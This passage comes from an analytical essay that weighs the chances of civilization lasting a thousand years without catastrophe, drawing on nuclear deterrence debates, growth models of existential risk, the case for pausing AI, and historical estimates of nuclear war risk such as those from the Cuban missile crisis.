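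It isn't clear how the number of warheads affects the yearly risk. Waltz thought that once both sides could retaliate, extra warheads didn't affect either side's safety. If he was right, the cuts after 1986 did little to change the chance of war, and the present increase won't change it much either. Fewer weapons mean fewer opportunities for accidents, and perhaps less destruction if war comes. But Waltz also thought that a few hundred warheads could destroy the United States or the Soviet Union as a functioning society, and both Russia and the United States still have thousands.

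### Near misses and Scott Sagan's reply

In January 1968, an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. An optimist can reasonably count this as a success, because the warheads failed safely, as designed. We can read many near misses the same way. When an officer catches a false alarm by checking a second sensor, the checks have worked, and if many such alarms have ended safely, the safeguards must be fairly good.

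Getting through twenty near misses without a disaster is evidence against bad safeguards, but it does little to distinguish good safeguards from excellent ones. If safeguards stopped 90% of near misses from becoming disasters, the chance of getting through all twenty would be about 12%. At 99% it would be 82%, and at 99.9% it would be 98%.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford (not the astronomer Carl Sagan), interprets the Thule flights differently in *More Will Be Worse* (2003), his reply to Waltz in a book they wrote together. Thule had a radar to detect Soviet missiles. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, kept one circling above the base so that if the radar went silent, the crew could say whether the Soviets had attacked or a communications link had failed. But the bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one of them had exploded, the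 blast would have looked like confirmation of a Soviet attack, which was the mistake the flights were meant to prevent. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters had thought of this.

Sagan's larger objection is that Waltz assumes states will do what their interests require. In practice, military organizations control the weapons, and they follow routines, notice what they have been trained to notice, and protect their own budgets and reputations. Sagan builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and there is little time to correct an error. Extra safeguards can make such a system harder to understand.

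Organizations may also learn very little from near misses. Senior officers have reason to blame the operators, so operators have reason to keep quiet. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorization. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after this incident or two others from the same crisis, and that commands repeated the dangerous operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. Wilson contrasts this with aviation, where investigators may spend years reconstructing a single crash. Near misses can make the world safer only if somebody studies them that way.

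Sagan also doubts that second-strike forces are as easy to build as Waltz thought. The US Navy's leaders resisted missile submarines until civilians intervened. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its submarines over an undersea cable and marked the cable's location with a sign on the beach, so the Americans found the cable and tapped it. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s.

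But the Chinese example also helps Waltz. For more than fifteen years China had a vulnerable arsenal and a hostile nuclear neighbor, and the Soviet Union considered a preventive strike but never made one. Deterrence may need much less than a well-run force. Sagan's evidence is more damaging on accidents, because fear of retaliation cannot stop a war that nobody has decided to start. Relying on that fear can even make such a war more likely, since forces ready to retaliate within minutes leave little time to recognize a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. Sagan wanted Russia and the United States to keep small arsenals instead, with the weapons stored apart from their missiles.

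Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) jokes that the debate is unfair because Sagan needs to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Over a thousand years, that is a serious disadvantage for Waltz, but its size depends on how often the danger arises. Sagan gives good reasons to expect accidents but doesn't estimate how many would lead to war.

### What a thousand-year claim needs

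People who defend the present order often fail to distinguish three claims: that the yearly risk is already tiny, that it is falling, and that the world would survive a failure. Someone could accept any one and reject the other two.

In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. He expected frightened leaders to de-escalate quickly after a few warheads had exploded. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, describes the world in his theory as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets".

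If he was right, most nuclear wars would stop before they killed ten million people. Suppose the chance of nuclear use is 1% a year, and one such event in ten grows into a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%, and the chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is 37%. If only one in a hundred does, the chance rises to 90%. But nobody has had to limit a war in which both sides were using nuclear weapons, so there is no direct evidence for either fraction. Even if humanity could rebuild after a full-scale war, the catastrophe would already have happened.

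A falling risk is enough only if it falls fast. If the risk of full-scale nuclear war starts at Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, it would have to halve about every seven years to give the world a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. If it starts at 0.1%, it would have to halve about every 73 years. Better locks and hotlines could produce some of that decline, but each fix removes a particular danger, and a world that advances in small steps and grows no wiser may eventually run out of easy fixes. If the risk stopped falling at 0.03% a year, the chance of lasting the next thousand years would be about 74%.

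The thousand-year claim therefore holds only if the yearly risk is tiny for most of the period. Waltz's phrase "approaches zero" is too vague to settle this, because it could describe a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and only the lower risk would make a thousand safe years likely. His claim also covers only major war between nuclear states. Fear of retaliation can't prevent an accidental release from a laboratory, and it may not restrain an attacker nobody can identify, so civilization could still fail because of biotechnology even if nuclear war became almost impossible.

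## The case that safety needs growth or a transition

People who expect luck to run out and those who trust deterrence mostly take the present level of technology as given. Other writers think staying at this level is the problem, and look for safety in further growth or one large transition.

### Why stopping might be dangerous

The physicist David Deutsch gave the broadest version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice, and he thinks most past societies stayed that way by discouraging people from criticizing inherited ideas. Such a society can handle the problems its ancestors solved, but sooner or later it meets a new one and cannot create the knowledge to solve it in time. Deutsch holds that all failures come from a lack of knowledge, so the only lasting protection is to keep creating knowledge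 quickly.

The status quo trajectory allows small improvements, so it isn't quite static in Deutsch's sense, but people in it would learn much more slowly than they do now. His argument is a good reason to think an unforeseen problem will eventually overwhelm a slow society, but we can't tell from it when that will happen. Some foraging societies lasted tens of thousands of years with very little change in their tools, but they didn't face the danger of nuclear weapons.

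The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), adds that the danger depends on where progress stops. If it had stopped in the 1920s, people would have kept burning fossil fuels with no good way to replace them. A halt in the near future could be worse if deadly viruses had become easy to engineer but no one could yet reliably stop them. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall unless she reaches the top. The comparison works only if there is a top and the rest of the climb is safer than staying put.

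In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model the yearly risk of existential catastrophe as depending on the level of technology, which brings both dangers and protections. If technology stops at a level with any risk, the risk never falls, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Further progress can raise that chance above zero only if it makes the risk fall fast enough.

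Going back to an earlier stage of development would not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument changes when the horizon is a thousand years rather than forever. In an invented example, one world stops advancing and faces a constant risk of 0.1% a year. Another keeps advancing, and its risk doubles to 0.2% a year for fifty years before new protections reduce it to 0.001%. The table compares these worlds with two other possibilities.

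| Path | Chance of catastrophe in 1,000 years | Chance of catastrophe in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% a year | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% for 50 years, then 0.001% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.2% a year that never falls | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Constant 0.01% a year | 10% | 63% |

Advancing is far safer than stopping at a risk of 0.1% a year. Over a thousand years, it would lose that advantage only if the risk during the fifty dangerous years were almost ten times higher, at about 2% a year. If the world could stop at 0.01% a year, advancing would make it no safer over the first thousand years, but much safer over ten thousand. If the expected fall in risk never came, advancing would be the worst choice.

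### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The example simply assumes that the risk falls. Aschenbrenner (2019), in an earlier draft that he wrote alone, gave an economic reason to expect it. He divides the economy into two parts. One produces ordinary consumption, *C*. The other produces safety, *H*, which includes pollution control, secure laboratories and treaties against nuclear proliferation. He then assumes:

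**Yearly risk = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)**

The exponent ε (epsilon) measures how strongly the risk responds to consumption, and β (beta) measures how strongly it responds to safety output. In Aschenbrenner's illustration, ε is 0.4, so 1% more consumption raises the risk by about 0.4%. He sets β at 0.3, so 1% more safety output lowers it by about 0.3%. If consumption and safety output both doubled, the risk would rise by about 7%. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubled, the world would need about two and a half times as much safety output.

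The effect of growth therefore depends on how ε compares with β.

| | A fixed share of people work on safety | The share rises as people get richer |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls toward zero | Risk falls toward zero |
| ε somewhat above β | Risk keeps rising | Risk can rise at first and then fall toward zero |
| ε far above β | Risk keeps rising | Catastrophe is certain eventually |

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably somewhat above β, because the danger to civilization seems to have grown over the past century even as people began to spend money on preventing such catastrophes, having spent almost nothing before. He found no good data on safety spending, however. He also calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". In that case, ε is so far above β that danger grows faster than people can remove it, even if nearly everyone works on safety. If research gets harder as quickly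 as some recent evidence suggests, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 would be enough to produce it.

If the hopeless case is false, growth can help because extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while staying alive does not. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, a fairly standard estimate, someone whose income doubles gets only about 35% as much benefit from an extra dollar. Giving up 1% of income then takes twice as many dollars but hurts only about 71% as much as before, while life is worth at least as much to that person as it was. A richer society therefore has reason to spend a larger share of its income on safety, even if it cares little about the distant future.

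If γ is exactly 1, giving up 1% of income hurts equally at every income. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1, because the yearly risk then eventually falls exponentially. If γ is 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, which is too slow, and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero.

Even the slow decline would help a good deal over a thousand years. If a yearly risk of 0.1% fell to half that after a hundred years, a third after two hundred, a quarter after three hundred and so on, civilization would have about a 79% chance of lasting a thousand years, although its chance of lasting forever would still be zero.

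In their main simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk at 0.1% a year, technological growth at 2% and γ at 1.5. The risk rises for about 25 more years and then falls, eventually halving about every 170 years. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some see a similar pattern in pollution. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is about 65%. This safety greatly slows the growth of consumption, which is eventually only 0.8% a year when technology would allow 2%.

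Aschenbrenner's earlier simulation also started with a risk of 0.1% a year but gave only a 19.3% chance of survival. Thirty years of faster population growth, which made the economy permanently larger, raised that chance to 20.8% because people sooner became rich enough to care about safety. The yearly risk rose at first, and even hundreds of years later an observer would have concluded that growth had made the world more dangerous. Aschenbrenner sees this as a reason for caution, since predictions over such long periods are hard to test.

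These percentages are the chances of surviving forever. A 65% chance involves as much total risk as about 430 years at a constant 0.1% a year, and a 19.3% chance as much as about 1,650 years. Stopping growth at today's risk would leave a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, so growth is safer over that period in the later simulation. In the earlier one, stopping might do just as well for the first thousand years.

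A world that advances only in small steps would benefit very little from this process. If technology grew by 0.1% a year instead of 2%, the formula behind the 65% figure implies the risk would take about 3,500 years to halve, even with ideal policy. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Aschenbrenner had already made the stronger claim in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

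### Doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's model is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but in *High risk, low reward* he doubts that it fits the main dangers. Consumption drives climate change, because people burn fuel to make what they consume. But the danger of engineered pandemics comes from better ways to analyze and synthesize biological material, and it would grow with that knowledge even if consumption stayed constant. He also argues that we can't simply replace consumption with technology in the model's formula. Technology helps produce both consumption and safety, so we would have no reason to expect Aschenbrenner's proofs to still hold.

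Thorstad adds that safety research can create new dangers. To protect Earth fully from asteroids, people would need a way to deflect them, but someone could use the same method to send one toward Earth. Thorstad points out that leading pessimists oppose deflection research for this reason.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids Thorstad's criticism. In that model, technology itself raises the risk unless people give up some of the consumption it makes possible, and the risk can still rise and then fall. This is a good answer to the objection about consumption. But they also assume that society could always reduce the risk by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that assumption.

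Their results also depend on governments choosing the best policy. Thorstad points out that safety from global catastrophe is a public good, so each country would rather leave the expense to others. A country with 5% of the world's people might save only one of its own citizens for every twenty lives it protects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while other technology speeds up, and the faster growth reduces the chance of permanent survival to zero.

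Nuclear weapons fit the theory badly. One participant in an online discussion of a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* observed that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on dangerous technology however rich they become. The United States was already the richest country in the world in the 1960s, and although that wealth gave Americans more to lose, it also paid for the largest nuclear arsenal the country has ever had.

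Some evidence suggests that societies devote more of their resources to safety as they grow richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But people who buy medicine or vote for clean air get much of the benefit themselves. It is harder to persuade them to pay for protection that mostly helps foreigners and future generations.

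Matt Clancy mainly asks whether faster science is worth its dangers, especially the danger that terrorists will learn to design deadly viruses. He compares the expected deaths with science's past gains in health and income. The benefits would outweigh the harm if the new dangers killed fewer than about 0.15% of people a year on average and could not end civilization.

That limit is very high, allowing about 12 million deaths a year with today's population. A world just below it could be better off with faster science and still repeatedly lose ten million people. Clancy measures human welfare, and a policy can improve welfare on average while making a thousand years without catastrophe less likely.

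Clancy's preferred forecasts come from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%. He finds that both groups expect far fewer deaths than his limit allows.

The answer changes once Clancy allows for the end of civilization. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the experts' figures imply that speeding up science is not worthwhile if the future is worth more than about a hundred years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the same conclusion to hold. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters. The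 case for growth as a route to safety therefore depends partly on which forecasters are right about biological risk.

### A single dangerous passage

Growth would lead civilization out of the present danger gradually, but one large change might also do so. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from step risk, which people face once while going through a change. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Ord calls step risk "transition risk". Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk, so leaving that condition sooner reduces the total danger. Going through a change faster doesn't reliably reduce a step risk. In Bostrom's example, running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of being blown up.

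The distinction also limits the case for growth. Halting technological development would not remove the danger from existing technology, such as nuclear weapons. But if the danger comes from developing new technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a complete halt is the safest path. A halt might prevent many future dangers from advanced biotechnology, for example.

A transition makes people safe only if it leads to something that can suppress the remaining dangers. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in almost every field. Such an authority could end arms races and inspect every laboratory. Bostrom also argues that it may be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous technologies,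 because it could help people deal with them. If the others came first, people would have to survive those and then face superintelligence.

Suppose the transition leads to a yearly risk of 0.001%. If the alternative is staying at 0.1% a year, attempting the transition improves the odds of lasting a thousand years as long as its own chance of disaster is below about 63%. If the alternative is staying at 0.01% a year, the limit is only about 9%. Ord's guess of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI is well below the first limit and slightly above the second.

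This calculation counts every disaster as equally bad. A failed transition to superintelligence might kill everyone, while most nuclear wars and pandemics would leave survivors. Many people would reasonably refuse a 10% chance of extinction even if it removed a much larger chance of losing ten million lives.

The passage could also succeed and lead to permanent tyranny. A world government strong enough to stop every dangerous project could stop its critics too, and no rival state would be left to defeat it or to show its subjects a better life. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed there was about a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. That government might prevent every war and pandemic. The world could then go a thousand years without a catastrophe as defined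 here, but the government itself would be an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner leaves this danger out of his model.

### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to popularize the idea of a technological singularity. He meant the point at which technology creates minds that surpass people in every way, after which nobody can foresee what will happen. He thought this was the most likely non-catastrophic future. But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) asked how civilization might fare without it.

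Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to make full use of faster computers. Huge software projects fail, demand for better hardware disappears, and powerful AI never arrives. Software has developed very differently since then, so a deliberate halt is now a more plausible way to reach such a future. Vinge thought slower progress might give people time to catch up with what they already knew, but could also make their survival through the century more doubtful, because the threats from war and environmental damage would remain.

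Vinge described three possible futures. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back to Cold War levels of nuclear confrontation. In the foundation's summary of the talk, everything goes wrong on one "bad afternoon", after which humanity dwindles to extinction. In "The Golden Age", population settles at about three billion, and education and better communication make people more tolerant and farsighted. Medicine also keeps old people young, so they have a personal stake in the coming centuries. In "The Wheel of Time", civilization repeatedly falls and recovers.

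Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age. The Golden Age is even less likely if people grow no wiser, because Vinge's version depends on people becoming wiser. His other two futures contain catastrophes, although humanity survives in one of them. He assigned no probabilities to these scenarios and admitted that nobody knows how dangerous nuclear deterrence is.

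Vinge saw self-sufficient settlements in space as the best hope for long-term survival. Separate settlements would also give people many histories to learn from instead of one. But even this transition has a step risk. Vinge conceded that having cheap access to space comes very close to having a weapon of mass destruction.

### What a long halt to AI would mean

A long halt to AI would make the thousand-year question practical, even though few people expect technology to stand still. Governments would be holding back the technology most likely to transform civilization while keeping their nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI with no end date. Even they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a long delay, and suggest that genetically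 engineered geniuses could help people do it safely. They treat the halt as a way to prepare for a transition, but if the preparations failed, the halt could last for centuries.

Scott Alexander expected a future without AI to be "short and grim" in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), his review of a debate about pausing AI. He thought humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it didn't, he expected economic stagnation, rising authoritarianism and falling birth rates to slowly ruin its institutions. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thought there was a more than 50% chance that humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years.

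The two percentages measure different outcomes. Venezuela's decline was terrible, but most Venezuelans survived it, and Alexander didn't say how much of his 50% is extinction. If the risk were 50% in each of ten centuries, the chance of avoiding both death and decline would be only about 0.1%. Alexander made no such forecast, and he gave little evidence for the 50%. He thought short, careful pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of social collapse, and he did not conclude that AI companies should hurry.

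Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), warned that any world government able to enforce a ban on AI would greatly increase the risk of tyranny. Alexander found this worry silly, because global treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or ignore them. He may be right about the next few decades. Over centuries, though, a ban would get harder to enforce if computers kept improving, since people might eventually be able to train a dangerous system on a laptop. Governments would then have to control ordinary computers or give up the ban. They would face less of this pressure if all technology advanced very slowly.

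Bostrom argues that people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget that the alternative is dangerous too. He compares it instead to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure aging and reduce threats such as war and new bioweapons. He also expects the background risk to civilization to rise without superintelligence, as other powerful technologies appear.

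In his simplest calculation, he assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left and that superintelligent medicine would extend this to 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

This result comes almost entirely from aging and would be the same in a world with no nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show that the status quo is dangerous for civilization. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, so his calculation gives no weight to the loss of all future generations. In a note to the online version, he says that he set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk, and that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for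 accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, while researchers make AI safer. The wait is short because existing people keep dying in the meantime. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival could accept a much longer wait, as Bostrom argued in 2003. For that person, the main drawback of waiting is the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.

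Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a century of research would reduce this to 1%. If the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes were 0.01% a year, waiting the century would raise humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90% to 98%. At 0.1% a year, waiting would leave that chance at about 90%. At 1% a year, waiting would reduce it to 36%.

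## How large the yearly risk of nuclear war is

Nobody can measure the yearly risk of nuclear war directly, because no country has ever used nuclear weapons against another that had them. Researchers have instead tried to rule out figures that seem too high or too low, combined the probabilities of the events that would lead to war, and asked experts and skilled forecasters. It matters most whether the risk is above or below about 0.07% a year, the level that gives the world an even chance of going a thousand years without nuclear war. Most published estimates are higher, though often for reasons a skeptic could reject.

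### Ruling out the extremes

Hellman reaches his estimate of 1% a year by elimination. He rules out 10% because the world has gone sixty years without a nuclear war. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1%, by which he means roughly 0.3% to 3%. Over ten years he informally polled about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low.

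Sixty years without nuclear war support the upper limit on the yearly risk but not the lower one. Hellman rejects 0.1% because he finds it hard to believe that present policies could last a thousand years, but that is the point in dispute. Someone with Schlesinger's confidence in deterrence could accept the rest of the argument and still put the risk at 0.01%. Many people in the polls share Hellman's intuition, but this is weak evidence because no one has observed deterrence over such a long period.

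Hellman later gave a better reason in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. He dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and counts one major crisis in the next 66 years, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At that rate, there would be about fifteen such crises in a thousand years. Given how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, he thinks at least one of the fifteen would probably lead to nuclear war.

This version depends on a judgment about one crisis, which historians can at least investigate. If crises like Cuba were the only source of danger, Hellman's lower limit would be correct only if each had at least about a 7% chance of ending in nuclear war. Their frequency is also uncertain, because he is working from a single case. Even if such crises happened only once every 300 years on average, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one in any 66-year period.

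### How close the Cuban missile crisis came

In October 1962, American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and almost all his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by an invasion. He kept the discovery secret for a week by pressing newspapers not to publish it, and in that time he came to prefer a naval blockade. An undelivered version of his televised speech announced that the air strikes had already taken place. Hellman doubts that today's media would give a president a week to think.

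An invasion of Cuba would have been more dangerous than anyone in Washington knew, because Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons to repel one. This did not become public until 1992. McNamara later said that the invading forces would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons, and that the United States would have had to respond with its own.

The worst day was October 27. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member, the captain thought a world war might already have started and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo. This was the submarine Ord cited, on which another officer restrained the captain. The same day, an American spy plane got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters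 carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. About an hour after the plane strayed, a Soviet missile brought down another spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that shot down a spy plane, but Kennedy changed his mind.

Waltz would have predicted his restraint, since he feared nuclear war. But leaders' fear could do little to restrain the few officers on the submarine and in the fighters over Alaska, who were under great stress and had nuclear weapons at hand.

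The people who managed the crisis disagreed widely about the danger. C. Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, said he and his colleagues saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at "one in 100". According to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy thought the odds of war were "somewhere between one out of three and even". The table shows what these odds would imply if a similar crisis came every 66 years.

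| Chance that one crisis ends in nuclear war | Equivalent yearly risk | Chance of getting through fifteen crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 21% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.76% | 0.003% |

Kennedy was talking about war, which might have stayed conventional, so the rows based on his odds may exaggerate the nuclear risk. Even so, choosing between his odds and Bundy's nearly settles the thousand-year question. If each of fifteen crises carried a risk of about 4.5%, the world would have an even chance of getting through them all. That risk is closer to Bundy's figure than to Kennedy's.

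Neither man knew at the time about the nuclear torpedo or the battlefield weapons, and that is a reason to raise both estimates. Hellman suggests the submarine had about a 25% chance of firing, since one of the two officers wanted to. But two officers are a tiny sample, and the story depends heavily on one crew member's memory.

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials are overconfident about how well leaders can control a nuclear crisis, because they credit good management with outcomes that partly depended on luck. If he is right, we should give less weight to reassuring estimates from people who believe they managed the crisis well, including Bundy's. It is still hard to turn luck into a probability, because we don't know whether most captains in that submarine would have fired, in which case the world was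 extremely lucky, or only one in a hundred, in which case the outcome was what we should have expected.

The Cuban missile crisis was the worst of many incidents. The political scientist Andrew Bennett counts twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them or might have considered it, and thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorized detonation. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, or about 0.8 a year since 1945. If incidents continued at that rate, the world would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years without nuclear war only if no more than about 1 in 1,200 of them led to war. Sixty incidents without a nuclear war are far too few to show whether the fraction is that low.

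Some recent estimates made during a crisis are as high as Kennedy's. In the fall of 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). The Russians withdrew from the city, so the estimate was never tested. A few tactical weapons would probably have killed far fewer than ten million people, but the episode is a reason to doubt that such crises happen only once every 66 years.

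### Adding up the ways a war could start

Engineers often estimate the risk of a rare disaster by studying the early steps toward it, which happen more often. Hellman's example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. Before the crash, Concorde tires had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of tires on slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who studied those failures could have seen that the plane was less safe than its perfect record suggested.

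In 2008, Hellman applied this method to one path toward nuclear war. He estimated how often events that could start a major crisis occur, how likely such an event is to become a major crisis, and how likely that crisis is to lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. For the last probability, he used a range of 1% to 50%, which includes both Bundy's and Kennedy's odds. He concluded that this path alone carried a 0.02% to 0.5% risk of full-scale nuclear war each year. He judged this at least as dangerous as living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

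If the total yearly risk were 0.02%, the world would have an 82% chance of going a thousand years without a full-scale nuclear war. At 0.5%, the chance would be 0.7%. Hellman regards the range as a lower bound because he left out every other path to war. It therefore doesn't contradict his later estimate of 1%. But someone who thinks the other paths add little could accept his 2008 analysis and still expect deterrence to last.

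Accidental escalation is one of those other paths. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, study a war in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that the other has attacked and launches its missiles in reply. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the American system, a false alarm has to pass through several stages:

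1. A satellite or radar picks up signs of a possible attack. Officers hold a Missile Display Conference to check them.
2. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, the officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president.
4. The president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated reply.

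Most alarms end at the first stage. But during a crisis, the officers may need only one kind of sensor, because they already have other reasons to expect an attack. They might also treat a broken sensor as a sign of sabotage. Barrett and colleagues therefore calculate the risk separately for calm periods and crises. For each, they multiply the number of false alarms that reach a leader each year by the probability that the leader launches in response. Their base case adds the two results. An alternative case assumes that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, so it includes only the risk from crises. Both cases assume that Soviet and Russian procedures are roughly similar to American ones.

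The *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the main inputs.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences, United States, 1977–1983 | 43 to 255 a year |
| Threat Assessment Conferences, same period | None or two a year |
| Missile Attack Conferences | None known in the United States, one equivalent in Russia |
| Time to decide after warning of land-based missiles, in calm periods | 2 to 20 minutes for Russia, 8 to 22.5 for the United States |
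| Time to decide after warning of submarine missiles, in calm periods | At most 1 minute for Russia, 2.5 for the United States |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in calm periods | Anywhere from 0 to 100%, averaging one third |
| The same chance during a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100%, averaging one half |

The Russian case came in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russia's leaders decided not to respond. A Soviet satellite had also mistakenly reported an attack in 1983, but that alarm did not get as far.

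Nobody knows how likely a leader is to launch, so Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability as equally plausible, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, they lower the average to one third to account for the one known case in which leaders held back. They have no comparable case from a crisis, so they keep the average for crises at one half.

These assumptions largely determine the result. Suppose one false alarm reaches a leader every 37 years, which is how long these warning systems had existed when Barrett and colleagues were writing. If a third of such alarms led to a launch, the risk of inadvertent war in calm periods alone would be about 0.9% a year. The middle 90% of their launch probabilities gives a range of about 0.07% to 2%. If leaders launched on only one alarm in a hundred, the risk would be 0.03% a year, and the world would have about a 76% chance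 of avoiding such a war for a thousand years. All these estimates are consistent with the known history.

Barrett and colleagues also consider a terrorist nuclear explosion that Washington or Moscow mistakes for an attack by the other, but they call their values for this "somewhat arbitrary". According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), such methods can involve large uncertainties, depend heavily on assumptions, and are often more useful for finding ways to reduce a risk than for measuring it. Barrett and colleagues report in a summary of their work that lowering alert levels part of the time would make inadvertent war less likely, but they want further study of whether it would make a deliberate attack more likely.

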